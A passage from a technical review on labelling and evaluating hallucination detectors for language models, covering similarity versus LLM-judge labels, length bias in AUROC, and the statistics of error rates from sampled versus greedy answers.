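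The correctness prompt was also longer and contained a step-by-step decision procedure, which might have explained the improvement. To check, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short correctness prompt and a long support prompt, and ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini. Switching the definition from support to correctness raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71 with the short prompts and from 0.31 to 0.74 with the long ones. Lengthening the correctness prompt made little difference, and lengthening the support prompt lowered agreement.

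A second experiment tested whether true additions caused the false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol cut 138 acceptable answers to their core by only deleting words. Under the support prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Extra material therefore caused many of the false alarms, but not all.

### How answer length distorts labels and scores

A label that penalises long answers does more damage if the detector also reacts to length. Santilli and colleagues worked out why. Let A be the detector's true AUROC, a the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If, among answers that really are right and among those that really are wrong, the labelling errors have no relation to the detector's scores, their result simplifies to

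measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a true AUROC of 80% is measured as 71%, and a true AUROC of 70% as 64%. Both measured values are too low, but the better detector still scores higher. Random labelling errors therefore make two detectors harder to tell apart without favouring either, as long as there are enough questions.

The formula fails when the label's errors and the detector's scores share a cause. For example, a detector might measure only length and give long answers a higher risk score. If half of the answers are right, and both the right and the wrong answers are half short and half long, length carries no information about correctness and the true AUROC is 50%. But if the label wrongly marks every long right answer as a hallucination, all the answers labelled right are short, while two thirds of those labelled wrong are long. Counting ties as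 half, the measured AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6, or 83%.

Many real detectors react to length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of 30 tokens has a probability of 0.04. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the EigenScore detector's scores correlate with answer length at 0.83 and 0.89 for the two models tested.

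Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors on four models and four datasets under seven kinds of label. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with real detectors under the word-overlap and embedding labels, but ranked last under the LLM judge's labels. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a similar result for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, where the length of a single answer, used as a detector, had an AUROC of 93.4% with ROUGE-L labels and 63.4% with LLM-judge labels. Length is a modest signal, still above chance with the judge's labels because wrong answers tended to be longer, but it looks much stronger than it is when ROUGE-L supplies the labels.

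Another experiment in *The Illusion of Progress* repeated the sentences in the model's answers, which made the answers longer without changing their content. The AUROC measured with ROUGE-L on Natural Questions rose from 85.2% to 93.5% after one repetition and to 96.4% after four.

The recall version of ROUGE-L avoids this bias because extra words cannot lower its score. But a model can score well by listing several answers, one of which is right.

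Long answers are harder for judges too. With the correctness prompt, the three judges that agreed best with Valjakka and colleagues' main annotator differed from that annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Some of the increase may reflect uncertainty in the human labels, because a long answer contains more claims to check.

### The case for similarity

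Much of the length problem goes away if the model's answer and the gold answer are both short phrases. *The Illusion of Progress* compares a prompt without examples to one with five short sample answers. The AUROC below is the probability that a measure gives a right answer a higher similarity score than a wrong one, where GPT-4o-mini judges which answers are right.

| Measure | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
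|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 87.8% | 92.1% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| BERTScore | 76.9% | 84.8% | 73.0% | 77.0% |

Similarity can therefore rank answers fairly well even where no single threshold cleanly separates right from wrong. The word-based measure did better than the embedding-based one here, so embeddings don't always improve on word overlap. Neither result applies directly to sentence-embedding cosine, but the advantage of matching formats probably does.

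Similarity is also easy to compute and reproducible, and it can give partial credit. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that their binary labels record neither partial correctness nor the severity of an error. A continuous distance could record both, but the tests on changed quantities suggest that it often does not for numbers.

### The limits of LLM judges

A judge's labels are harder to reproduce. Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with the same correctness prompt on the same Llama answers in two experiments and got kappas of 0.756 and 0.811. A provider can also replace a hosted model, and then nobody can regenerate the original labels.

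The correctness prompt also relies on the judge model's own knowledge. To decide whether a date the answer adds is false, the judge needs the right date, which the gold answer may not contain. With this prompt, Llama-3-8B, a small judge, missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations.

A judge's errors can distort comparisons in the same way length does. Santilli and colleagues warn that if one model serves as both the judge and part of the detector, its mistakes may appear in both the label and the score and inflate the AUROC. They also note that judges need much more computation than similarity measures.

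A few easy test cases will not reveal these weaknesses. All seven judges, including Llama-3-8B, passed a six-case check of whether they could follow the correctness prompt. Valjakka and colleagues recommend comparing any automatic label with a small set of human labels before using it. The human labellers must judge what the benchmark is meant to measure, because strong agreement on whether the reference supports an answer would not show that the labels capture factual correctness.

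## How are many sampled answers turned into one label?

A correctness check that works on one answer works on several. To compute the error rate for a question, the researcher:

1. samples N answers, each in a separate run with the same prompt and temperature;
2. checks each answer against the gold answer, and records Zⱼ = 1 if answer j is wrong and Zⱼ = 0 if it is right;
3. adds up the Zⱼ and divides by N.

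Suppose ten runs on the Australian question give Sydney five times, Canberra three times and Melbourne twice. Seven of the ten answers are wrong, so the label is the error rate, 0.7. The hallucination risk on this question is p = 0.60, so the label is a little too high, and another ten runs might give 0.5. Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that the error rate equals p on average, and that no other estimator that equals p on average varies less.

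### Why the error rate is right on average

An estimator is unbiased if its average over endless repetitions of the procedure equals the true value. Each Zⱼ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is p. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

E[ŷ] = (p + p + … + p) / N = p

With N = 2, for example, both answers are right with probability 0.16 (label 0), exactly one is wrong with probability 0.48 (label 0.5), and both are wrong with probability 0.36 (label 1). The average label is 0.48 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.60, although no single label can equal 0.60.

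This property carries over to training because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label. Miftakhova and Zaytsev show that, for any fixed probe, the expected loss with the noisy label ŷ equals the loss with p itself. The noise makes training less precise but does not change the probe's training target.

### Why no other unbiased estimator varies less

Keeping the first answer and throwing away the other nine is also unbiased, but that label is always 0 or 1. The proof that the error rate has the lowest variance of all unbiased estimators starts from the fact that the order of the answers carries no information about p. Let T be the number of wrong answers. Any particular sequence with T wrong answers has probability

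pᵀ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵀ

wherever in the sequence the wrong answers fall. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University illustrate this with coins: if 5 of 17 tosses were heads, every arrangement of those 5 heads is equally likely, whatever the coin's bias. Statisticians therefore call T a sufficient statistic.

If an estimator depends on the order of the answers, averaging its values over all orderings with the same T can improve it. The expected value stays the same, and the variance cannot rise, because averaging removes only variation unrelated to p. For example, averaging turns the estimator that keeps only the first answer into the error rate, T/N, because the first answer is wrong in that share of the orderings.

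It remains to show that T/N is the only unbiased estimator based on T. Suppose there were another, and let d(T) be the difference between the two. Both have expected value p, so the expected value of d(T) is zero for every p. With N = 2, this means

d(0)(1 − p)² + 2d(1)p(1 − p) + d(2)p² = 0

If we divide by (1 − p)² and write r for p/(1 − p), we get d(0) + 2d(1)r + d(2)r² = 0 for every positive r. A quadratic with any non-zero coefficient has at most two roots, so all three values of d must be zero and the two estimators are identical. The same argument works for any N. This property is called completeness, and the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem combines it with sufficiency to show that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than T/N. Averaging an unbiased estimator over all outcomes with the same T gives an unbiased function of T and never raises the variance, and T/N is the only such function.

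The theorem leaves out biased estimators, and some of them come closer to p. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bernoulli experiment* gives one that minimises the worst-case expected squared error:

(√N × ŷ + ½) / (√N + 1)

It pulls every label towards 0.5, so ten wrong answers out of ten give 0.88 instead of 1. With N = 10, its expected squared error is smaller than the error rate's when p is between roughly 0.17 and 0.83, and larger outside that range, so it would make labels worse on questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

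### What the proof assumes

The answers must be independent draws, such as those from separate runs with fresh random seeds. Ten answers requested in a single prompt are not independent, because the model produces each one with the earlier ones in its context. The ten best results of a beam search are not random draws. If all ten runs mistakenly use the same seed, the label is still right on average, but it is no more precise than a label from one sample.

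The correctness check must also be reliable, because its mistakes do not average out. If the check passes a share m of wrong answers and flags a share f of right ones, the expected label is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

In Valjakka and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini with the correctness prompt had m ≈ 0.16 and f ≈ 0.12. At those rates, a question with p = 0.60 would have an expected label of 0.55, however many answers the researcher drew. The error can be much larger on a single question. If the check always rejects "Canberra" because the gold answer reads "Canberra, ACT", the label is 1 every time. Miftakhova and Zaytsev acknowledge that systematic checking errors break the guarantee, and add that the argument does not apply to creative or open-ended tasks, where answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong.

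### How temperature changes the quantity estimated

The proof also assumes a fixed temperature, because p is different at each one. For the Australian question, with its one-token answers, the risk can be worked out exactly:

| Temperature | Probability of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Approaching 0 (greedy) | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.63 |

At very low temperatures, almost all the probability goes to Sydney, which is wrong. Raising the temperature to 0.5 gives Canberra a larger share, and raising it further spreads probability to Melbourne. If Canberra and Sydney swapped probabilities, the risk would be 0.55 at temperature 1 and would fall towards 0 as the temperature fell.

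Other decoding settings have similar effects. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens at each step. With k = 2, it would exclude Melbourne and lower the risk at temperature 1 to 0.45/0.85, or 0.53.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev sample at temperature 1 because it leaves the model's distribution unchanged and spares the researcher from choosing a setting. They did not test how well the resulting probes work when the model runs at other temperatures, and they advise caution in that case. If the operator knows the deployment settings, sampling with those settings is safer because the labels then reflect the risk users will face. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based one of their training labels on the share of correct answers among 20 samples at temperature 1.5, but they tested the trained models at 0.6.

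The effect of temperature varies between studies. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) ran each question ten times at each temperature. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose for every model and dataset, and some small models lost more than 60% of their accuracy. Two other papers found much smaller effects. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions for four recent models, and the share of questions with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points for documents of 32,000 tokens, and temperature 0 gave the highest accuracy in only 60% of the configurations.

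Labels made at different temperatures can differ for individual questions even when their average stays the same. Suppose one question has an error rate of p = 0.6 at temperature 1 and a wrong greedy answer, while another has p = 0.4 and a right greedy answer. The average error is 0.5 both at temperature 1 and at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), but each question's label changes by 0.4. The significance test in *Blind Men and the Elephant* measures net change, so it would also not detect shifts that cancel out.

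### How researchers have used repeated answers

Kadavath and colleagues did not average the verdicts on their 30 answers per question when they trained a model to predict its own success. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, the training set held 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". With q as the predicted probability of success, the total loss on these copies is

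−20 log q − 10 log(1 − q) = 30 × [−⅔ log q − ⅓ log(1 − q)]

The bracket is the cross-entropy loss for a single soft target of ⅔, so training on the copies has the same effect as training on the success rate (one minus the error rate). Kadavath and colleagues needed unusually large training batches of 7,680 examples because the individual verdicts were noisy.

They also point out that a success rate may not measure knowledge. If the task is to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers at random is right about 75% of the time. The label correctly gives the risk of a wrong answer, but it does not mean that the model "knows" the answer with 75% confidence.

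Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024), in *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, varied the question as well as the answer. To train a detector called HalluciBot, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite each of 369,837 questions in five ways, then answer the original and the five rewordings once each at temperature 1. The share of these six answers that are wrong estimates the average risk of a wrong answer across the six wordings, which may differ from the risk for the original. Rewording raised the average error rate to about 36%, from about 32% when all six answers were to the original wording.

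Watson and colleagues then reduced each rate to a binary label: 1 if any of the six answers was wrong, otherwise 0. This changes what the label estimates. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in N answers is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A question with p = 0.10 would receive the label 1 about 47% of the time with six answers and 65% of the time with ten. Drawing more answers therefore makes the label 1 more likely without bringing the label closer to p. In HalluciBot's training set, about a fifth of the questions labelled 1 had only one wrong answer out of six, but they have the same label as questions with six wrong answers. In two thirds of the training questions, either all six answers were right or all six were wrong.

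Lugoloobi and colleagues trained some probes to predict the numerical success rate using squared error, which, like cross-entropy, is lowest when the prediction equals the expected label. For other probes, they made two kinds of binary label from repeated answers. Maj@K records whether the most common of K answers is right, and Pass@K records whether at least one is. On the Australian question, where the error rate settles at 0.60, the most common answer across many samples is Sydney, so the Maj@K label is failure. The Pass@5 label is success 92% of the time, because five answers are seldom all wrong. Maj@K suits a system that takes a vote, and Pass@K suits one that can verify several attempts, but neither gives the risk that a single sampled answer is wrong.

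### Weighting answers by their probability

In an appendix, Miftakhova and Zaytsev define several alternatives to the plain error rate. One gives more weight to answers that are more probable under the model. For each sampled answer aⱼ with |aⱼ| tokens, they compute the log-probability per token and turn it into a weight:

ℓⱼ = log p(aⱼ | x) / |aⱼ|

wⱼ = exp(ℓⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

The label is then Σⱼ wⱼZⱼ, the total weight of the wrong answers. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long answers from receiving tiny weights.

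The trouble is that this counts probability twice. Sydney already appears more often among the samples because it is more probable, and the weight then multiplies its share by its probability again. With one-token answers and many samples, the label for the Australian question approaches

(0.45² + 0.15²) / (0.45² + 0.40² + 0.15²) = 0.58

This is also the risk at temperature 0.5, because halving the temperature squares the probabilities too.

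The difference from 0.60 is small here, but it can be larger. If the right answer has probability 0.40 and six wrong answers have probability 0.10 each, the risk is still 0.60, but the weighted label approaches 0.06/0.22, or 0.27. Miftakhova and Zaytsev say the bias gives too much influence to probable wrong answers. It also gives too much influence to probable right answers, so the label can be far too low, as in this example.

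Weights make sense when the samples come from a different distribution than the one of interest, a technique called importance sampling. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) gives the standard weight, which is a draw's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. When the two distributions are the same, every weight is 1 and the result is the plain error rate. A researcher who had sampled at temperature 1 could estimate the risk at temperature 0.5 by weighting each answer by its probability at 0.5 divided by its probability at 1. When the target is known only up to a constant, researchers commonly divide the weights by their total, which introduces some bias, as *BR-SNIS* (2022) explains.

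The model's probabilities can also help if each distinct answer is counted once. A researcher who sees Sydney and Canberra and reads their probabilities knows that p is between 0.45 and 0.60. Ten right-or-wrong verdicts could not establish these bounds. The optimality proof covers only estimators that use the verdicts alone, so it does not rule out using the probabilities as well. The bounds are less useful for long answers, where the probability is split among many wordings.

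Another of the alternatives compares the typical probability of wrong and right answers:

ŷ = σ(mean ℓ of the wrong answers − mean ℓ of the right answers)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Miftakhova and Zaytsev call this the relative probability mass of incorrect and correct answers, but taking a mean within each group removes the information about how many answers fell into it. On the Australian question the label approaches 0.46, even though most answers are wrong. If all the samples are right or all are wrong, one of the means does not exist, and the formula substitutes a value based on the gold answer's log-probability. Judging by HalluciBot's data, that could happen on a large share of questions.

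### Averaging the distances

The remaining alternatives replace the right-or-wrong verdict with semantic dissimilarity. The mean semantic dissimilarity is

ŷ = (1/N) Σⱼ (1 − sim(aⱼ, g))

where g is the gold answer. By the same argument as for the error rate, this is an unbiased estimate of the expected dissimilarity of a sampled answer, and it converges to that value as N grows. For the Australian question, the limit is

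0.40 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.1875

Let D₁ be the average dissimilarity of the wrong answers and D₀ that of the right ones. The limit is then pD₁ + (1 − p)D₀. It equals p if every wrong answer has a dissimilarity of 1 and every right answer has a dissimilarity of 0. Otherwise it equals p only by coincidence. Here p is 0.60, D₁ is 0.3125 and D₀ is 0, so the label approaches 0.1875 instead of p as the number of samples grows.

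Ranking questions by mean dissimilarity can also fail, because D₁ differs between questions. Suppose the model is wrong 90% of the time on a question about a year, but the encoder gives the wrong years a dissimilarity of only 0.10 from the right one. If right answers score 0, the mean dissimilarity is 0.09, less than half the value for the Australian question, although the risk is higher.

The last alternative applies the probability weights to the dissimilarities, Σⱼ wⱼ(1 − sim(aⱼ, g)), so it has both problems. The table shows the value each label approaches as the number of samples grows. The second question is the one with six equally likely wrong answers, each with an invented dissimilarity of 0.30. All answers are one token long.

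| Label | Australian question | Six wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weighted error rate | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Relative probability mass | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Mean semantic dissimilarity | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Weighted semantic dissimilarity | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Only the error rate recovers the risk of 0.60 on both questions.

### Training on semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' detector score, also uses many samples but no gold answer. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, and the entropy is

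H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of answers in group C. For the Australian question, H is about 1.01 with natural logarithms. If the capital were Melbourne, p would rise from 0.60 to 0.85, but H would stay the same. A model that answered "Sydney" every time would have an entropy of 0 and a risk of 1. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method is not suited to consistent errors of this kind.

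Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) used semantic entropy as a training target in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. For each question, they generated one greedy answer and stored the model's internal activations, either from just before the answer began or from its end. They also sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and computed their semantic entropy. To get a binary label, they split the entropies into a low and a high group, choosing the threshold that made the values within each group as similar as possible. They then trained a probe to predict the group from the stored activations, so the probe needs no extra samples once trained.

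This makes it possible to train on questions without known answers, which no label based on an error rate allows. The probe learns to predict whether the model's answers vary, which helps detect errors only to the extent that variation and error go together. They fell together in one experiment by Kossen and colleagues, where giving Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered the average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The researchers still needed gold answers to test how well their probes detected errors.

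## Is the error of a single greedy label variance or bias?

On any one question, the error of a greedy label is bias. In their appendix, Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead call the semantic dissimilarity of the greedy answer a single-point estimate "with O(1) variance regardless of N", meaning that its variance does not shrink as N, the number of sampled answers, grows. In their main text, however, they call the greedy correctness label "a deterministic constant" and work out its bias. Both labels come from the same greedy answer, so the same description should fit both.

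The distinction matters in practice because drawing more answers reduces variance but does nothing to bias.

### Errors on one question

The bias of an estimator is its average over endless repetitions minus the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance between its individual values and their average. Together they make up the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value:

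mean squared error = bias² + variance

The true value here is the hallucination risk p, which is 0.60 on the Australian question. Apart from numerical effects in the hardware, greedy decoding returns Sydney on every run, and the encoder always gives the same text the same vector. The semantic dissimilarity of the greedy answer is always 0.30, so its variance is zero and its entire error, 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30, is bias. The greedy correctness label is always 1, so its variance is also zero and its bias is 1 − 0.60 = +0.40.

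A label from one answer sampled at temperature 1, by contrast, has variance but no bias. The label is always 0 or 1, so its variance is p(1 − p) = 0.24. With N answers, the variance of the error rate is p(1 − p)/N.

The error of a sampled verdict is still variance after the researcher records the verdict or fixes the random seed, because variance describes the procedure. Another seed could have given another verdict, and the verdicts average to p over all seeds, whereas no seed changes the greedy answer. Similarly, Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that averaging over samples and fixing the seed reduce noise without changing the mean, while lowering the temperature changes the mean.

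An estimate can sometimes avoid both bias and variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reading the model's token probabilities directly when the answer is a single token. On the Australian question, adding up the probabilities of the wrong answers gives exactly 0.60 without sampling. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove sampling noise, because this can reduce the variance by "injecting bias into the estimator".

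### Errors across questions

The O(1) claim does hold if the variance is taken across questions. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's probability of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The greedy answer is wrong whenever p, the probability of a wrong answer, is above 0.5, so the greedy correctness label rounds p to 0 or 1. The label's errors lie between −0.5 and +0.5. Across questions they average zero and have a variance of 1/12, or a typical error of 0.29. This variance does not depend on N, so drawing more answers cannot reduce it.

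In Miller's example, scores from one sampled answer per question have a total variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from sampling. With greedy answers the total is still 1/4, but all of it comes from differences between questions. Greedy decoding has therefore turned the sampling variance into variance between questions, which averaging over answers cannot remove.

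Wang measured a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. In comparisons between pairs of models, sampling caused most of the noise at temperature 0.8 and differences between questions caused most of it at 0.2, though the total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

The same split determines how precisely a researcher can estimate a model's average score on a benchmark. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, show that with n questions and N sampled answers to each, the variance of the average is

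(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nN) + σ²/n

where μ is the mean of the question-level probabilities and σ² is their variance. Only the first term falls as N grows.

Zhang and colleagues then compared greedy answers with 50 sampled answers per question at temperature 0.7. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and 29.0% with sampling. The standard errors were 1.65 and 1.00 points, so the greedy average was less precise even though greedy decoding has no sampling variance. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, greedy decoding scored higher, at 74.5% against 71.1%. When they repeatedly drew 1, 5, 10 or 20 answers per question from their pool, the estimates approached the 50-sample score as the number grew, but the gap between that score and the greedy score stayed the same.

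The average bias can therefore go either way. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that a small vision-language model's accuracy on the MMMU benchmark was 45.4% with greedy decoding and 41.1% with sampling at temperature 1. Greedy labels would understate that model's average risk. The average bias can also be small when the biases on single questions are larger, because positive and negative ones cancel.

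Greedy results can also be unstable when the model changes slightly. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), researchers trained a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model several times with different random seeds. Accuracy varied between seeds by 2.7 to 9.6 points under greedy decoding and by 0.4 to 1.0 points under sampling. Greedy decoding had made the model repeat itself endlessly, which is much less likely when the answers are short phrases.

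Scatter across questions harms a probe if it doesn't average out in training. Suppose a probe cannot tell apart 1,000 questions that all have p = 0.60. If each label comes from one sampled answer, about 600 of the labels are 1, and the probe learns to output about 0.60. If each question has a greedy correctness label instead, the probe learns to output the share of questions on which the greedy answer is wrong. If that share is also 0.60, the errors cancel. But if the greedy answer is wrong on all 1,000, as it is on the Australian question, the probe learns to output 1, and training on more questions of the same kind would not correct it.

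Miftakhova and Zaytsev warn that a probe trained on greedy labels may learn "decoding artifacts" instead of risk. They also prove a high-probability bound on how far a trained probe's expected loss on new questions can exceed that of the best probe in the same class. The part of the bound due to sampling noise falls in proportion to 1/√(mN) when the training set has m questions with N answers each. The proof assumes that answers are randomly sampled, even when N = 1, so the bound does not cover greedy labels, whose errors need not average out.

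### When does the greedy label beat sampling?

A biased label can still be closer to p than an unbiased one if the unbiased one is noisy enough. The comparison below follows from the definitions rather than from an experiment, and it assumes a perfect correctness check.

Let a be the smaller and b the larger of p and 1 − p. The greedy correctness label matches the majority if it is 1 when most sampled answers are wrong, or 0 when most are right. Its error is then a, and its squared error is a². Otherwise, its squared error is b². The error rate is unbiased, so its mean squared error equals its variance, p(1 − p)/N = ab/N.

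On the likelier side, the greedy label wins when a² < ab/N, which simplifies to

N < b/a

On the other side, the greedy label would beat N samples only if N < a/b, which is impossible because N is at least 1 and a/b is at most 1. At best it ties with a single sample, when p = 0.5.

| p | Greedy label, likelier side | Greedy label, other side | One sampled answer | Error rate, N = 10 | Break-even b/a |
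|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.024 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.0099 | 0.00099 | 99 |

At p = 0.9 or p = 0.1, a greedy label on the likelier side is more accurate than the error rate from up to eight samples and as accurate as the rate from nine. But the greedy label's advantage is small compared with how much worse it can be. At p = 0.99 it is off by 0.01, while a ten-sample error rate is typically off by 0.03, a difference that would matter in few applications. A greedy label on the less likely side at p = 0.9 is off by 0.9.

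When a question has only two possible one-token answers, the greedy label always matches the more likely outcome, but with more answers it may not. If the right answer has probability 0.40 and six wrong ones have 0.10 each, the greedy label is 0 although p is 0.60. The reverse can happen when the model splits its probability among several wordings of the right answer. If a wrong answer has probability 0.30 and three correct wordings have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, the greedy label is 1 although p is only 0.30. Miftakhova and Zaytsev point out that the bias approaches −1 in extreme versions of the first case and +1 in extreme versions of the second.

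The verdict on one random sample lands on the wrong side with probability a. Among questions with the same p, the greedy label therefore has a smaller average error than a random sample if it lands on the wrong side less often than that. At p = 0.9, this means on less than 10% of the questions.

Averaged over a whole benchmark, the greedy label loses its advantage after a few samples. In Miller's true-or-false example, the greedy label has a mean squared error of 1/12 and the error rate from N samples has one of 1/(6N), so the two tie at N = 2 and three samples are better. Real benchmarks usually have more questions with p near 0 or 1. Wang finds that a Beta(μ, 1 − μ) distribution, where μ is the model's average accuracy, fits question-level accuracies well. If μ is 0.5 and the greedy label always falls on the likelier side, its mean squared error is 0.057, against 0.125 for one sample. The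 two methods then tie at about 2.2 samples, so three are again better. The break-even point would be higher on a benchmark where nearly every question had p close to 0 or 1.

### Bias and variance in the running example

For the Australian question, b/a is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, so the greedy correctness label is more accurate than one sample but less accurate than two. The table also includes the similarity labels, each treated as an estimate of p = 0.60.

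| Label | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy correctness label | +0.40 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Verdict on one sampled answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Error rate, N = 10 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Semantic dissimilarity of the greedy answer | −0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Mean semantic dissimilarity, N = 10 | −0.41 | 0.002 | 0.17 |

The error rate is by far the most accurate of the five. The mean semantic dissimilarity also uses ten answers but has a larger error than either greedy label. Almost all of that error is bias, because the label converges to about 0.19 instead of 0.60. Raising N from 10 to 1,000 would cut the error rate's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.00024, but the mean dissimilarity's would stay at about 0.17 because averaging doesn't correct the mismatch between similarity and correctness.

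The greedy answer's dissimilarity comes second only because 0.30 happens to be closer to 0.60 than 1 is. If Canberra and Sydney swapped probabilities, p would be 0.55 and the greedy answer would be right, with a dissimilarity of 0. The squared error of that dissimilarity would rise to 0.30, while that of the ten-sample mean dissimilarity would be about 0.14.

Xi and colleagues measured how much averaging helps an unbiased label and a biased one on real questions. They split 20 sampled answers to each of their TriviaQA training questions into two halves. They built a label from between 1 and 10 answers in one half and compared it with the share of correct answers in the other, after subtracting that other half's sampling noise.

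For Qwen3-14B, the root mean squared error of the plain share of correct answers fell from 0.239 with one answer to 0.077 with ten, close to the 0.076 predicted by dividing 0.239 by √10. The biased label was the average output of a probe that estimates, from the model's activations just before each answer, how likely that answer is to be right. Its error was slightly lower with one answer, at 0.229, but fell only to 0.187 with ten. If its variance also shrinks as 1/N, an error of about 0.18 would remain however many answers the researchers drew.

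The probe's outputs are not similarity scores, so the size of this remaining error can't be used to estimate the error of mean dissimilarity. Mean dissimilarity should still follow the same pattern, because the error of any average of biased scores falls at first and then levels off as more scores are added. A smaller error also doesn't guarantee better training. Xi and colleagues found that training on the less accurate probe label produced a model with better-calibrated stated confidence.

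### Errors in the correctness check

The error rate is also biased if the correctness check makes systematic mistakes. With the mistake rates of GPT-5-mini in Valjakka and colleagues' tests, the expected label on the Australian question is about 0.55 instead of 0.60, which makes the squared bias 0.0025. At N = 10 the variance is about ten times as large, so the check's mistakes hardly matter. The two are equal at around 100 samples, and beyond that a better check helps more than further answers.

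Checking whether an answer is correct can also add variance, even to a greedy label. If a language model judges the answers and the researcher samples its verdicts, the same greedy answer may pass on one run and fail on the next. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, recommend computing a detector's AUROC with several judge models and prompts, then averaging the results. As a rule of thumb, averaging over four judges halved the standard deviation of the measured performance.

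Averaging over judges helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Ielanskyi and colleagues show how much a systematic error can distort a comparison. When they chose the correctness check that most favoured each detector, the share of cases in which perplexity ranked among the top three rose from 12.5% to 44.4%.

### Does the bias affect the ranking?

Mean squared error measures how close a label is to p, but AUROC depends only on how the labels rank the questions. The similarity labels' low values therefore don't reduce AUROC as long as riskier questions receive higher values.

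Taking more samples doesn't always make the label rank questions correctly by risk. Suppose the model always answers a second question correctly, but in long sentences that each have a dissimilarity of 0.40 from a short gold answer. The risk on this question is 0, but its mean semantic dissimilarity is 0.40 at every N. The Australian question's label approaches 0.19 and can never exceed 0.35, the value for Melbourne. The label therefore scores a question the model always gets right as riskier than one it gets wrong 60% of the time, however many samples are used. The greedy answers' dissimilarities, 0.40 and 0.30, also put the two questions in the wrong order.

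The greedy correctness label ranks these two questions correctly, giving 0 to the second and 1 to the Australian one. The error rate also ranks them correctly, unless all ten sampled answers to the Australian question are right, which would produce a tie and has a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

The greedy correctness label has only two values, so a question with p = 0.55 gets the same label as one with p = 0.95 if the greedy answer is wrong on both. This can make a crude detector look as good as a precise one in testing. On Miller's true-or-false test, a detector that output p exactly would have an AUROC of 100% against greedy labels, and so would one that only reported whether p was above 0.5. Against labels from one sampled answer per question, the precise detector would have 83% and the crude one 75%. The noise in the sampled labels lowers both results but leaves the difference visible.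 If the deployed system decodes greedily, 100% is the relevant figure for both detectors, because each predicts every greedy error.

### How precise is the error rate?

The standard error of the error rate is the square root of its variance, √(p(1 − p)/N). It gives the typical distance between the label and p.

| p | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
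| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

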